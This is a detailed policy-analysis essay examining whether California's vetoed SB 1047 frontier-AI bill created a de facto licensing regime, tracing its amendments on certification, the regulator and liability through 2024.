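# The de facto licensing objection to California's SB 1047

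## What SB 1047 proposed and what counts as a license

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have set safety duties for developers of the largest AI models. Critics argued that it amounted to licensing because companies would, in practice, need the state's permission to build and release their most advanced systems. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that it "doesn’t require licensing or permission to train or deploy any models."

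People disagreed about whether SB 1047 created a licensing system partly because the bill changed so much between February and August that they were often arguing about different versions, and partly because they used "license" in different senses. The word has a fairly settled core meaning, a much broader one in federal administrative law, and a loose one in political argument, where it can mean almost any rule that companies worry about.

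### Who was covered, and by what duties

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The Senate passed it in May, by 32 votes to 1 according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly passed a heavily amended version on August 28, and the Senate approved it a day later. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports votes of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, so no developer had to comply with it.

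The duties applied to anyone who trained a "covered model". From the start, the bill defined these mainly by computing power, as models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Assembly committee estimated in June that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of that.

The February text went further, also covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks, however little computing its developer had used, and any model that fell short on a particular benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability". Dean Ball, a policy analyst, quoted the text at length in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, an essay published in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the week the bill was introduced. Ball worried that the clause would cover startups, because open-source developers keep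 matching older giant models with much smaller ones. *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the wording "largely unintelligible" because the bill did not define its key terms. This bears on licensing because a developer that can't tell whether a law applies may want an official to tell it, and the official's answer then starts to matter.

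The California Legislature's June 5 text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) struck the similar-performance clause and added a cost threshold. Training now had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing rates. Senator Scott Wiener's office had already estimated that a model of that size would cost over $100 million in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems*, released the day the bill was introduced. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted in July that the bill fixed the dollar figure but let a new state office adjust the compute threshold. The California Legislature's final *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept both tests and also covered models that a developer made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10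 million.

The final text required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol for testing the model and reducing its risks. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model committing crimes with little human oversight, and other harms of similar gravity. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the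 Attorney General.

### How the text moved

The licensing objection rests on the bill's certification, regulator and liability standard, all of which changed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), written for a hearing on April 2, is the fullest official account of the March 20 version. A letter to Wiener from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) (2024) cites the July text section by section.

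| Version (2024) | Certification | Regulator | Liability standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7, as introduced | "Positive safety determination", which the developer certifies under penalty of perjury | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology, with power to charge fees | Developer must "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities |
| April 2 hearing (March 20 text) | Same; a good-faith error is excused if the developer reports it in time and stops operating the model | Same Division, which also advises the Attorney General | Same |
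| June 5 | "Limited duty exemption" replaces the determination; perjury penalty stays | Same Division | "Reasonable assurance", expressly less than full certainty |
| July | No exemption; certification of compliance under penalty of perjury | Division under a new Board of Frontier Models; it may change the compute threshold from 2027 | Reasonable assurance |
| August 15 amendments | No perjury penalty | No Division | "Reasonable care" |
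| Final, passed August 28–29 | Signed statement to the Attorney General within 30 days after first use or release, then yearly | Nine-member Board, which approves rules that the Government Operations Agency writes | Reasonable care |

At its hearing on June 18, the Assembly committee proposed amendments that abolished the limited duty exemption, under which a developer could escape most duties by its own finding. The amendments would also have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor accredited by the Division before using or releasing a covered model. The committee wrote in the same document that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". That may be so, but a certificate required before release is much closer to a license than anything in the final text, which required only a yearly audit.

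### What makes something a license

A license is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. An official must grant it before the act, can refuse it or attach conditions, and can revoke it. Some of these powers can be limited in practice (a person who passes the driving test is more or less entitled to a driver's license), but an arrangement that lacks one of them entirely is usually not a license.

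New drugs are the standard American example of licensing. A company may not sell one across state lines until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. The agency can reject the application, require particular labelling or further studies, and withdraw its approval years later.

Federal law sets detailed safety standards for cars, and the manufacturer certifies, on a label fixed to each vehicle, that the vehicle meets them. No federal official approves the design for safety before it goes on sale, although the Environmental Protection Agency must first issue a certificate for emissions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys and tests cars, investigates defects and can order recalls, and a carmaker that certifies falsely faces penalties. The safety label is a self-certification, meaning a company's own signed statement that it meets a rule. Self-certification can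 be demanding and expensive, and the penalties can be heavy, but it isn't a license because it takes effect without official approval.

Several other kinds of rule are also not licensing. A simple registration rule requires a company only to file complete paperwork telling the state that it exists. Disclosure rules require it to publish information. Under liability rules, the company makes its own decision, and a court can judge that decision after harm occurs. Even a flat prohibition, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, is not a licensing requirement if the developer makes the first judgment about the risk. Laws against selling contaminated food work the same way, since grocers don't need an inspector to approve each crate before they sell it.

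Critics can point to a much broader definition in federal law. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, defines "license" at 5 U.S.C. 551(8) to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters, memberships and statutory exemptions. This gives critics some support, because a scheme can count as licensing without using the word, and the certificates and statutory exemptions on the list sound like the certifications and limited duty exemption in early versions of SB 1047.

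I don't think it takes them very far, though.

The list in the statute ends with "or other form of permission", so each item on it is something that an agency grants. But under SB 1047, the developer determined for itself whether the exemption applied. The definition also applies to federal agencies, not California ones, and it establishes which procedures an agency must follow when it grants or revokes a license, not whether a given law requires one.

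A more useful test is whose approval is needed, before which act, and what happens if it is withheld. A new drug needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval before sale, and selling it without that approval is illegal. Before a new car is sold, only its manufacturer has to approve its safety.

The test also limits what counts as a "de facto license." Under a de facto license, developers need no formal permission but still cannot practically proceed without an official's assent. Proceeding after a refusal would not be automatically illegal, but it would have some other prohibitive consequence, such as a near-certain lawsuit that no board of directors would risk. There must still be an official whose assent would make the difference. A rule so costly that nobody can comply works like a ban, and one that merely raises costs works like a tax, but the burden alone does not make either a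 license.

### Who said "licensing"

The word "license" carried weight because prominent people had recently called for actual AI licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. Wiener wrote in May 2024 that "major voices in the AI space" had promoted a state license for releasing frontier models, and that he had rejected the idea.

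It is surprisingly hard to find a particular critic of SB 1047 who used the word "licensing" for the bill. Ball's February essay makes the licensing argument in substance, saying that models without a safety determination would exist "under the thumb of the State of California", but it never calls the bill a licensing scheme. Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball's follow-up reply to a blogger who had defended the bill, uses "license" once, in a remark that a wrong certification would mean a felony and not merely "a loss of license". The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, objected to the bill's burdens and liability without using the word. Ball and ITIF both accurately described the developer's first option as self-certification.

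Denials that the bill would require a license are easier to find than the accusation itself. They appear in the May letter, the Assembly committee's analysis, and Wiener's letter of July 1 to a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator. That letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), says that developers would not need "permission or a license from the government". Yet licensing is not among the claims it sets out to rebut one by one. The nearest is a charge that the shutdown and testing rules "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". A denial is weak evidence about who made an accusation, and Wiener also wanted to distinguish his bill from the proposals of 2023. "De facto licensing" is best read as a name for an argument that several critics made in parts, not as a quotation from any of them.

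### The objection in premises

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Certification: a developer must vouch for a model's safety at a stage when it cannot honestly be sure, so it needs some assurance that its answer will be acceptable.
2. Regulator: a state body receives the certifications, writes the guidance behind them and can change who is covered, so that body's view determines what is acceptable.
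3. Liability: the penalties are so heavy, and the standard so vague, that no sensible developer would go ahead against that view.

Therefore developers could not practically proceed without official assent, and the bill created a de facto license.

The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected to certification, saying that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". Andreessen Horowitz complained of the Division's "unchecked discretion" over which models the law would cover. Ball's follow-up essay argued more generally that once officials enforce a law selectively, what matters is who has the discretion. Howard argued that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big companies with large legal teams will be able to make them.

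Separately from the licensing question, Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations objected that the bill regulated how companies develop models rather than the harms from using them, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. One can hold that view and still accept that the bill contained no license, since rules can regulate a product before anyone is hurt without licensing it, as car safety standards do.

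The premises also depend on one another, because none of them alone amounts to licensing. Carmakers certify their own cars without an official's approval. A regulator is only an adviser if developers can safely ignore its guidance. And, as Wiener repeatedly pointed out, ordinary negligence law already made every AI developer in California liable for carelessness. The premise about the regulator matters most, because it is the only one that involves an official whose approval a developer might need.

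## Did the safety certification work as a permit?

The certification premise comes mostly from Dean Ball, who developed it in several pieces between February and May 2024. Ball argued that SB 1047 gave the developer of a frontier model two unattractive options. The developer could certify under penalty of perjury, before training began, that the finished model would be safe, or it could decline to certify and accept security, shutdown and monitoring duties that would make the model hard to sell and impossible to release openly.

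The February 7 text of the bill did offer two routes. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. It had to leave a margin for safety and consider how others might later modify the model, such as by fine-tuning it or removing its safeguards. If the developer made the determination, it had to send the state's new Frontier Model Division a certification explaining why, and it was exempt from most of the bill's duties. Otherwise, before training, it had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, follow official and industry guidance, and write a safety and security protocol.

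### Could anyone honestly sign?

In February, Ball asked in Hyperdimensional how a developer could rule out helping with an attack on critical infrastructure, when so much depends on how well the infrastructure is defended. Ball then tried a mock attack with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Posing as the IT director of a wastewater plant, Ball asked in broken English for an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote it. A real hacker would only have needed to add a malicious link and fake the sender's address.

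The email example is weaker than it looks. Under the February text, a capability counted as hazardous only if it enabled harm on the scale of a $500 million cyberattack, and only if that harm would have been much harder to cause without a covered model. GPT-4 was probably too small to be a covered model, as Ball acknowledged, so anyone could already get that email without one. Writing the same email would therefore not have counted as a hazardous capability in a bigger model. But a stronger model might do much more than write emails, and its developer would have to guess how competent unknown attackers and defenders would be.

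Ball also asked whether Apple could guarantee that a MacBook it had not yet built would never cause substantial harm. In April, in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, he asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have signed such a guarantee in the 1970s "with potential jail time on the line".

The bill required less than a guarantee of safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, listed the claim that it required one among four common misreadings. The earlier standard, to "reasonably exclude" a danger, was already weaker than a guarantee. The California Legislature's June 5 text lowered it to "reasonable assurance" and added that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The Apple comparison also omits the second route, under which Jobs and Wozniak could have refused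 to sign and still sold their computers with reasonable safeguards.

Ball's objection about timing was stronger. Developers can forecast a model's benchmark scores fairly well before training, but not every specific capability, because some emerge unexpectedly. The bill seems to have reflected this, since it gave only one basis for a determination before training. The new model had to be weaker, on all the relevant benchmarks, than a model that already had a determination or one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". Developers of models weaker than existing ones could therefore sign the certification before training, but the frontier developers the bill was mainly about generally couldn't.

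The California Chamber of Commerce argued from this that the bill blocked frontier training altogether, because a developer had to make the determination before training a model but couldn't make it without training and testing the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this "catch-22" in June and agreed that the timing was confusing. But a developer could train without a determination if it took on the duties, then test the finished model and make the determination afterwards. The Chamber had identified a drafting problem, since the early determination was nearly useless at the frontier, but not a barrier to training.

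### A $150 million training run

In *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, published in Hyperdimensional in May, Ball began a summary of the bill by saying that anyone who wanted to train a covered model had to sign a document under penalty of perjury. A few lines later, Ball explained that a developer could decline to sign and train the model anyway. Wiener denied that the bill required permission and rejected a state license, which shows what he intended but doesn't settle how the bill would have worked.

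Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $150 million, and expects the model to outperform every other model on the market. Every version of the bill covers this model. (From June, the cost threshold would have excluded some smaller runs. At the same price per operation, a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $98 million, which is below the threshold.) At each step, the questions are whose approval the company needs, before which act, and what happens if it doesn't get it.

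Under the February text, a company that decided it couldn't yet make a positive safety determination had to take several steps before training. It had to secure its systems, build the shutdown capability, write a protocol that met any criteria in the Division's guidance, and send the Division a copy. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but the company itself made that judgment. Ball described this stage as a regulatory process that might take months or years. The preparation might well have taken months, but the bill set no waiting period and gave the Division no power to reject a protocol.

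When training ends, the company tests the model. If it can now reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, it makes the determination and releases the model. Its certification can reach the Division as late as 30 days after the release, whereas a permit application normally comes before the act. If the tests leave too much doubt, the company can still release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remains. The company makes the first judgment in both cases. If the Division disagrees, it can advise the Attorney General, who can sue, but the release does not require the Division's approval.

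The Division could charge fees for all this, but the bill limited them to the reasonable cost of running the office. Ball guessed that filing a certification would cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. Even $90,000 would be 0.06 percent of the cost of this training run.

The California Legislature's April 16 text replaced the determination with a limited duty exemption, which would have changed little for this company. "Shall determine" became "may determine", so a developer could skip the question before training. This was a small change, because the February text had required developers to ask the question but hadn't required them to answer yes. By June the standard was also easier to meet. But the June text was harsher in one respect, because it applied the penalty of perjury to the post-training and annual certifications, which the February text had not done. The company still didn't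 need an official's approval to train or release the model.

Under the California Legislature's final text, there is no exemption to claim. The company takes on the duties before training, assesses the model before release, and sends the Attorney General a signed statement within 30 days after first using it. The statement must include an assessment of the risk that following the protocol will not be enough to prevent critical harm, so it is not a guarantee of safety. The signing officer must also describe how the company checked its own compliance. The company can go ahead without an official's approval.

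Only the auditor's certificate that the Assembly committee proposed in June would have worked like a permit, since the developer could not have legally released the model without it, though a state-accredited private firm would have issued it rather than an official. The committee's denial that the bill created a licensing regime is therefore correct about the developer's own certifications but least convincing about the committee's own amendment.

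### Perjury and honest mistakes

Even if signing the certification requires no approval, the signer might still want it. In February, Ball wrote that a signer who turned out to be wrong about the model's safety "would be guilty of a felony", even if they had no part in the harm. If that were true, no sensible executive would sign without some official reassurance, and the certification would start to work like a permit.

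Wiener replied in his open letter that perjury means intentionally lying to the government and that nobody is convicted of it for an honest mistake. Brookings made the same point and added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges because intent is hard to prove. California's Penal Code section 118 mostly supports them. A person who certifies something under penalty of perjury commits the crime only by willfully stating as true a material matter that "he or she knows to be false".

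Neither reply mentions section 125 of the California Penal Code, which treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement the speaker knows to be false. In *People v. Bass*, a 1959 California Court of Appeal case, a witness argued that he had not knowingly sworn to anything false. The court answered that he had at the very least spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know to be true, which might well be perjury in the circumstances. It also said that section 125 must be read together with other law, so the section doesn't make every mistaken certification a crime. But an executive who certified without qualification, and on little evidence, that a model not yet trained would be harmless might have run some risk of committing perjury without deliberately lying.

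That is still far from Ball's claim. The danger was in signing recklessly, and a careful signer could avoid it by qualifying the statement. The certification had to give the basis for the developer's conclusion, so the developer could describe the tests and state their limits. A lawyer could have helped with the wording, and no official had to approve the certification.

In May, Ball also cited as evidence the Senate Appropriations Committee's inclusion of "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's expenses. But the bill widened the crime of perjury, which can carry a prison sentence, so a budget estimate would include this cost whether or not honest developers were at risk. Ball more usefully asked what would count as lying in a field where experts disagree about good safety practice. Brookings acknowledged a related worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the perjury provision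 as a weapon.

Defenders of the bill also said that developers had 30 days to correct an honest error. The February text had no such clause, so this point doesn't answer Ball's first essay. The California Legislature's April 8 text did have one. Under that text, a developer that made a good-faith error still counted as complying with the rules on early determinations if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties.

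The deadline limited this protection. If training ended on June 1, the correction period closed on July 1, but misuse might come to light only months after release. After the deadline, the developer had to rely on the bill's general rule that a determination was unreasonable if it overlooked reasonably foreseeable risks. The bill defined these fairly narrowly as risks that another developer of a comparable model, a government body or a recognized testing organization had already identified by the time of release. A developer therefore still had a good defense after the 30 days if nobody had foreseen the risk.

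The August amendments removed the perjury penalty. According to Brookings, California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government replaced it, and the change might not have made much difference because perjury convictions are so rare. The change probably mattered more for the licensing argument, because the threat of prison was the main reason to think that an executive would want an official's approval before signing. Even a small chance of conviction can worry the signer.

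### The catch-22 for open models

Ball's argument is strongest for open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and modify them. In May, Ball wrote that these developers faced a catch-22 because they could not practically release a frontier model without the limited duty exemption, but the exemption's terms made open release nearly impossible.

Without the exemption, a developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release to prevent people from using the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm, or from building a derivative model that caused such harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user, but it can't do this with copies that other people download.

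The exemption was also difficult to claim because the developer had to account for later modifications, including hazardous capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much with this. Brookings reported that determined people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

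Wiener's letter gave two answers. The first was that the shutdown duty applied only to copies in the developer's possession, so publishing the weights would not violate it. The bill was less clear than the letter, because its definition of a shutdown then referred to computers in the possession of "a person", which could have meant anyone. The June 5 amendments narrowed this to the developer and operators of large computing clusters.

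His second answer was that a developer whose tests found no sign of extremely hazardous capabilities was "in the clear". This is roughly right, and it offers a way out of the catch-22. The developer could publish the weights if the tests were good enough to support the exemption, even allowing for modifications. If the tests showed that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer could neither claim the exemption nor easily justify open release, which was the bill's purpose.

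The difficult case would be if the $150 million model's test results were not alarming but couldn't reasonably exclude a danger. The company could offer the model through its own website, with monitoring, and argue that these were reasonable safeguards. That argument would be much harder to make for published weights, and a cautious company would keep them private. Given how immature safety testing was in 2024, a good share of future frontier models might have had similarly inconclusive results.

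That would have seriously burdened open development, but it isn't a permission requirement. An applicant who is refused a license can usually change the plan and apply again. Under the bill, developers had nothing to apply for, and the Division could not have made an unreasonably risky release lawful by approving it. For these models the rule would have worked more like a ban, with the developer initially deciding whether it applied. The difference might not matter to someone hoping to download the weights. Brookings also argued that the bill's effect on open release mattered only to the extent that existing negligence law did not already require similar care.

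Lawmakers removed the limited duty exemption in the summer, which weakened the licensing argument but did not necessarily make the bill easier on open developers. The Assembly committee thought it made little sense to exempt some very large models from a bill that treated such models as inherently risky. Without the exemption, no filing could release a developer from its duties, so the early bill's most permit-like feature was gone. Ball's version of the catch-22 no longer applied either, because there was no exemption to claim. But developers whose tests found no problems also lost the means to avoid those duties. They now had to maintain a protocol, review it every year and, in the final version, pay for annual audits. By the end of August, open developers had little to fear from the signed statement itself and more to fear from the possibility that the Attorney General would later call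 a release an unreasonable risk.

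## Could the regulator and the liability rules control what was released?

Even without requiring official approval, the state could have controlled releases if developers were too afraid of a regulator or a lawsuit to ignore official advice. Ball argued that this would happen because the regulator would gradually gain power and because courts would treat its non-binding guidance as the standard of care. Removing the perjury penalty in August did not settle either argument.

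### The Frontier Model Division's powers

The April 16 text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) gave the Frontier Model Division fourteen tasks, none of which let it approve or block a model. Most were clerical or advisory. The division would review developers' yearly certifications, publish summaries, charge fees and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also describe which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency and what the Governor could order in response, without changing the Governor's powers.

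Nathan Calvin made this point to Ball in a May 2024 podcast debate, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. Calvin, a policy lawyer whose employer, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, had co-sponsored the bill, argued that the Division was not a centralized regulator because it could neither issue licenses nor make rules. He was right about licenses but slightly overstated the point about rules. The Division could use its guidance to add criteria for developers' safety protocols, and so decide part of what a protocol contained.

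The powers changed a good deal over the summer.

| Power | Division, April 16 | Division, July 3 | Government Operations Agency and Board, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' yearly reports | Reviews them and publishes summaries | Same | None; reports go to the Attorney General |
| Safety guidance | Issues it | Issues it; developers must consider it | Agency issues it yearly with the Board's approval; developers must consider it |
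| Thresholds for covered models | Guidance only | Binding rules on computing power | Binding rules on computing power, with fixed minimum costs |
| Jury instructions | Proposes them to the Judicial Council | Same | None |
| Audits | Optional accreditation of auditors | Guidance on good practice | Binding rules for auditors |
| Fees | Up to the reasonable cost of its work | Same | None |

Ball misread two of these powers in May. In Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote that the Division could write the jury instructions for developers charged with perjury, and so help decide what counted as lying about safety. But under the April text the instructions were for "actions involving violations of Section 22603", which contained the safety duties and which the Attorney General enforced through civil suits. The earlier wording had referred to suits by injured individuals. The Division could also only propose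 instructions, which the Judicial Council, the policymaking body for California's courts, could decline. The listed factors included how a developer's protocol compared with those of similar developers. That comparison helps a jury judge carelessness, but it is little help in deciding whether an executive knowingly lied.

Still, the clause gave some support to Ball's wider argument, because a regulator that drafts jury instructions influences what counts as careful. The July 3 text of the California Legislature's *CA SB1047* went further by requiring the Division's proposal to cover how juries should take the Division's own regulations into account. The final bill dropped the jury instructions and put a similar list of factors in the statute.

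Ball also wrote that the Division could change which models the bill covered. Calvin replied in the Cognitive Revolution debate that the Division could only issue guidance on the thresholds, and that the sponsors had considered giving it rulemaking power but decided against it. The April text supports Calvin, so Ball's reading was wrong in May. But in June the California State Assembly's privacy committee proposed giving the Division that rulemaking power, and the July 3 text included it, which made Ball's reading correct.

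Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm's August 2 letter to Wiener, exaggerated when it said the new power came with no "requirements or guardrails". The Division had to consider how much computing power dangerous models had used, what thresholds federal law set, and what developers and academics thought. It still had a lot of discretion, and, as the letter pointed out, the rule for fine-tuned models had no minimum cost.

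The final bill mostly closed this gap by fixing minimum costs of $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning, which could change only with inflation or a new law. At the price in the earlier example, a training run that cost $100 million would already have exceeded 10^26 operations, so a lower compute threshold would not have covered any more newly trained models. The agency had slightly more room with fine-tuning, because a run at the initial threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost $22.5 million at that price. A lower threshold could have covered some projects costing between $10 million and $22.5 million. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, expected computing to become cheap enough by 2027 to close that gap too.

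### A regulator with too little to do

Ball worried more about how a regulator with few powers would spend its time. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball granted that the Division could not approve models and that, on paper, its staff would mostly file documents. But Ball argued that if the catastrophes that worried the bill's authors didn't happen, the staff would still want to show that their office was useful, and they would need politicians to protect its budget.

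Ball then imagines that many parents start using AI to teach their children at home, or choose private schools that use it to cut costs. Public enrollment falls, and California's very powerful teachers' unions press legislators to act. The Division has no authority over education, but it does regulate the models used for the tutoring, because Ball expects large general models to outperform specialized ones. Its staff therefore go back through their files and ask whether those developers really gave reasonable assurance that their models were safe. The Division sends a stern letter, then perhaps issues a subpoena or files a civil suit, and legislators later reward it with more staff and authority. Ball thinks doctors, lawyers or any other well-connected group could take the unions' place.

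This could amount to a de facto license, because a developer that needs the Division's goodwill to avoid a pretextual lawsuit has good reason to ask before releasing anything that might upset a powerful group. But the lawsuit is the least plausible part of this scenario. The Attorney General would have to bring it and persuade a court that the developer had broken duties about mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers. Lost teaching jobs would be irrelevant. Under the April text, a court could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The developer would probably win, although some companies might give in to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial.

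In the Cognitive Revolution debate, Ball compared the Division with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants. Ball said the United States had effectively made nuclear energy illegal after major accidents, and that AI hadn't even had its Chernobyl yet. Ball also noted that each agency would get its funding from the companies it regulated. This funding might make the Division too friendly to the industry, and would also protect the Division's budget from legislators who later became less worried about AI.

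Ball was wrong about the budget, because the April text put the fees into a fund that the Division could spend only after the Legislature appropriated the money. Legislators could therefore cut the Division's funding, though they might be slow to do so when it cost taxpayers nothing.

The bigger problem with the nuclear comparison is that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensing power from the day it opened in 1975, which it inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission. Its history may show that a regulator with the power to veto becomes too cautious, but it doesn't show how an office would gain that power if it started without it.

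Ball gave two rather different verdicts on the August amendments. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* argues that the Division "still exists in all but name" because the new Board had taken over most of its important functions. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, a second debate with Calvin that month, Ball said that these political worries were now significantly lower. Ball also said the bill could fail because the Government Operations Agency, which mostly runs back-office services such as personnel and IT, might publish vague memos, companies would tick the boxes, and everyone would become complacent. Ball didn't know which outcome was more likely. Complacency would be bad for safety, but this outcome is nearly the opposite of licensing.

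### How guidance might harden into rules

By August, Ball's argument depended more on the courts. The California Legislature's final text required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary negligence standard, roughly the caution a sensible person would use in the same situation. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. All of these factors were "relevant but not conclusive".

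The Attorney General could sue over any violation. If the violation had injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a later violation. For the $150 million model, that would be up to $15 million for the first violation and $45 million for a later one. The bill did not cap damages, so after a $500 million cyberattack, damages would matter much more than the penalty.

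Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional that the agency's guidance would become "de facto rules" whether or not it had legal force. The agency had to publish guidance by January 2027 and every year after that, including more specific versions of the duties in the statute. Suppose it recommends a particular test for biological weapons risk, and the company with the $150 million model uses a different one. Someone then uses the model in an attack. The Attorney General can tell the jury that the company ignored the state's advice, and the company has to explain why. Its lawyers can foresee this, so they tell it to run the recommended test from the start. Ball also feared that, because even a good safety plan was only one factor among several, developers would face "in essence, strict liability", meaning they would be liable for harm however careful they had been.

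Mowshowitz replied that the guidance was not mandatory. Developers only had to "consider" it. He called this a weak standard, one that confirmed that good advice affects what is reasonable. Calvin conceded more in the Cognitive Revolution debate, saying that the agency's guidelines, along with federal ones, would partly determine what reasonable care meant. Ball was therefore probably right that cautious developers would treat much of the guidance as a rule.

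The step to strict liability is much less convincing. Following the guidance gives a developer a good defense if juries treat it as the measure of care, but under strict liability developers pay however careful they are, so they have less reason to treat the guidance as a rule. Ball could fairly say that ignoring the guidance would still hurt a developer in court, while following it guaranteed nothing, because the bill had no safe harbor (a provision that protects anyone who takes certain steps). Juries might also be unforgiving after a catastrophe. Ball worried in the August debate that investigators might know which model an attacker had used but not how much it had helped, and that an ambitious prosecutor and one judge could then set a standard for the whole country.

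The wording of the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk also gave Ball some support. The ban depended on how risky the model was and did not address a careful developer that still released something unreasonably dangerous. A court would probably ask what the developer could have known, but the bill could have been clearer.

Even so, guidance that works as a rule is not a license, because it is the same for every developer and a company can follow it without asking permission. It might control how companies test their models, but it would not let an official decide whether a particular model could be released.

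Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, had proposed amendments that might have reduced the uncertainty. Ball read its letter to Wiener as proposing that a developer be liable for a critical harm if its safety plan was weaker than its peers' plans, but noted that others disagreed with this reading. The final bill made that comparison only one of several considerations. Legislators did abolish the Division, as Anthropic had asked. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", removed the perjury penalty, and limited penalties against developers to cases of harm or imminent danger. Mowshowitz wrote that many of the August changes followed Anthropic's suggestions, and Calvin said that the bill had adopted a good fraction of those suggestions, some in modified form.

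### Suits that developers already faced

Wiener answered the liability objection mainly by pointing to existing negligence law, which already let people harmed by a model of any size sue its developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cited section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which contains the duty behind such suits. Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was limited, because software usually comes with a contract and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract covers. The firm also pointed to the bill's new duties, audits and penalties. It was right that the bill added liability, but its point about contracts has little bearing on claims by people injured in an attack, who usually have no contract with the developer.

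Wiener also stressed that only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, and that attorneys general use such powers sparingly because their resources are limited. This would reduce the number of lawsuits, but it slightly strengthens the licensing objection. An official's approval offers more protection when no one else can sue, so a nervous developer might want to show the Attorney General its test results before release and hope for an encouraging reply.

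The reply would give the developer little protection, though. The bill contained no procedure for clearing a model, and an informal yes might not bind the next Attorney General. Injured people could still sue for negligence, perhaps using the developer's published protocol as evidence.

### A court order is not an approval

The Attorney General's power to seek an injunction was the closest thing in the bill to a veto. Wiener wrote in May that the Attorney General could stop a release only by proving an imminent threat to public safety. The July 3 text similarly let a court order a model shut down or deleted only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. Only a court could order a shutdown, although Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups could suddenly lose access to a model if the Attorney General ordered its developer to shut it down.

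The final text kept this limit for penalties against developers but dropped it for injunctions, so the Attorney General could ask a court to stop any violation. Mowshowitz still thought an injunction before any harm would be hard to get, and he may have been right, since a judge would have to grant it. But Wiener's assurance from May no longer matched the bill's wording.

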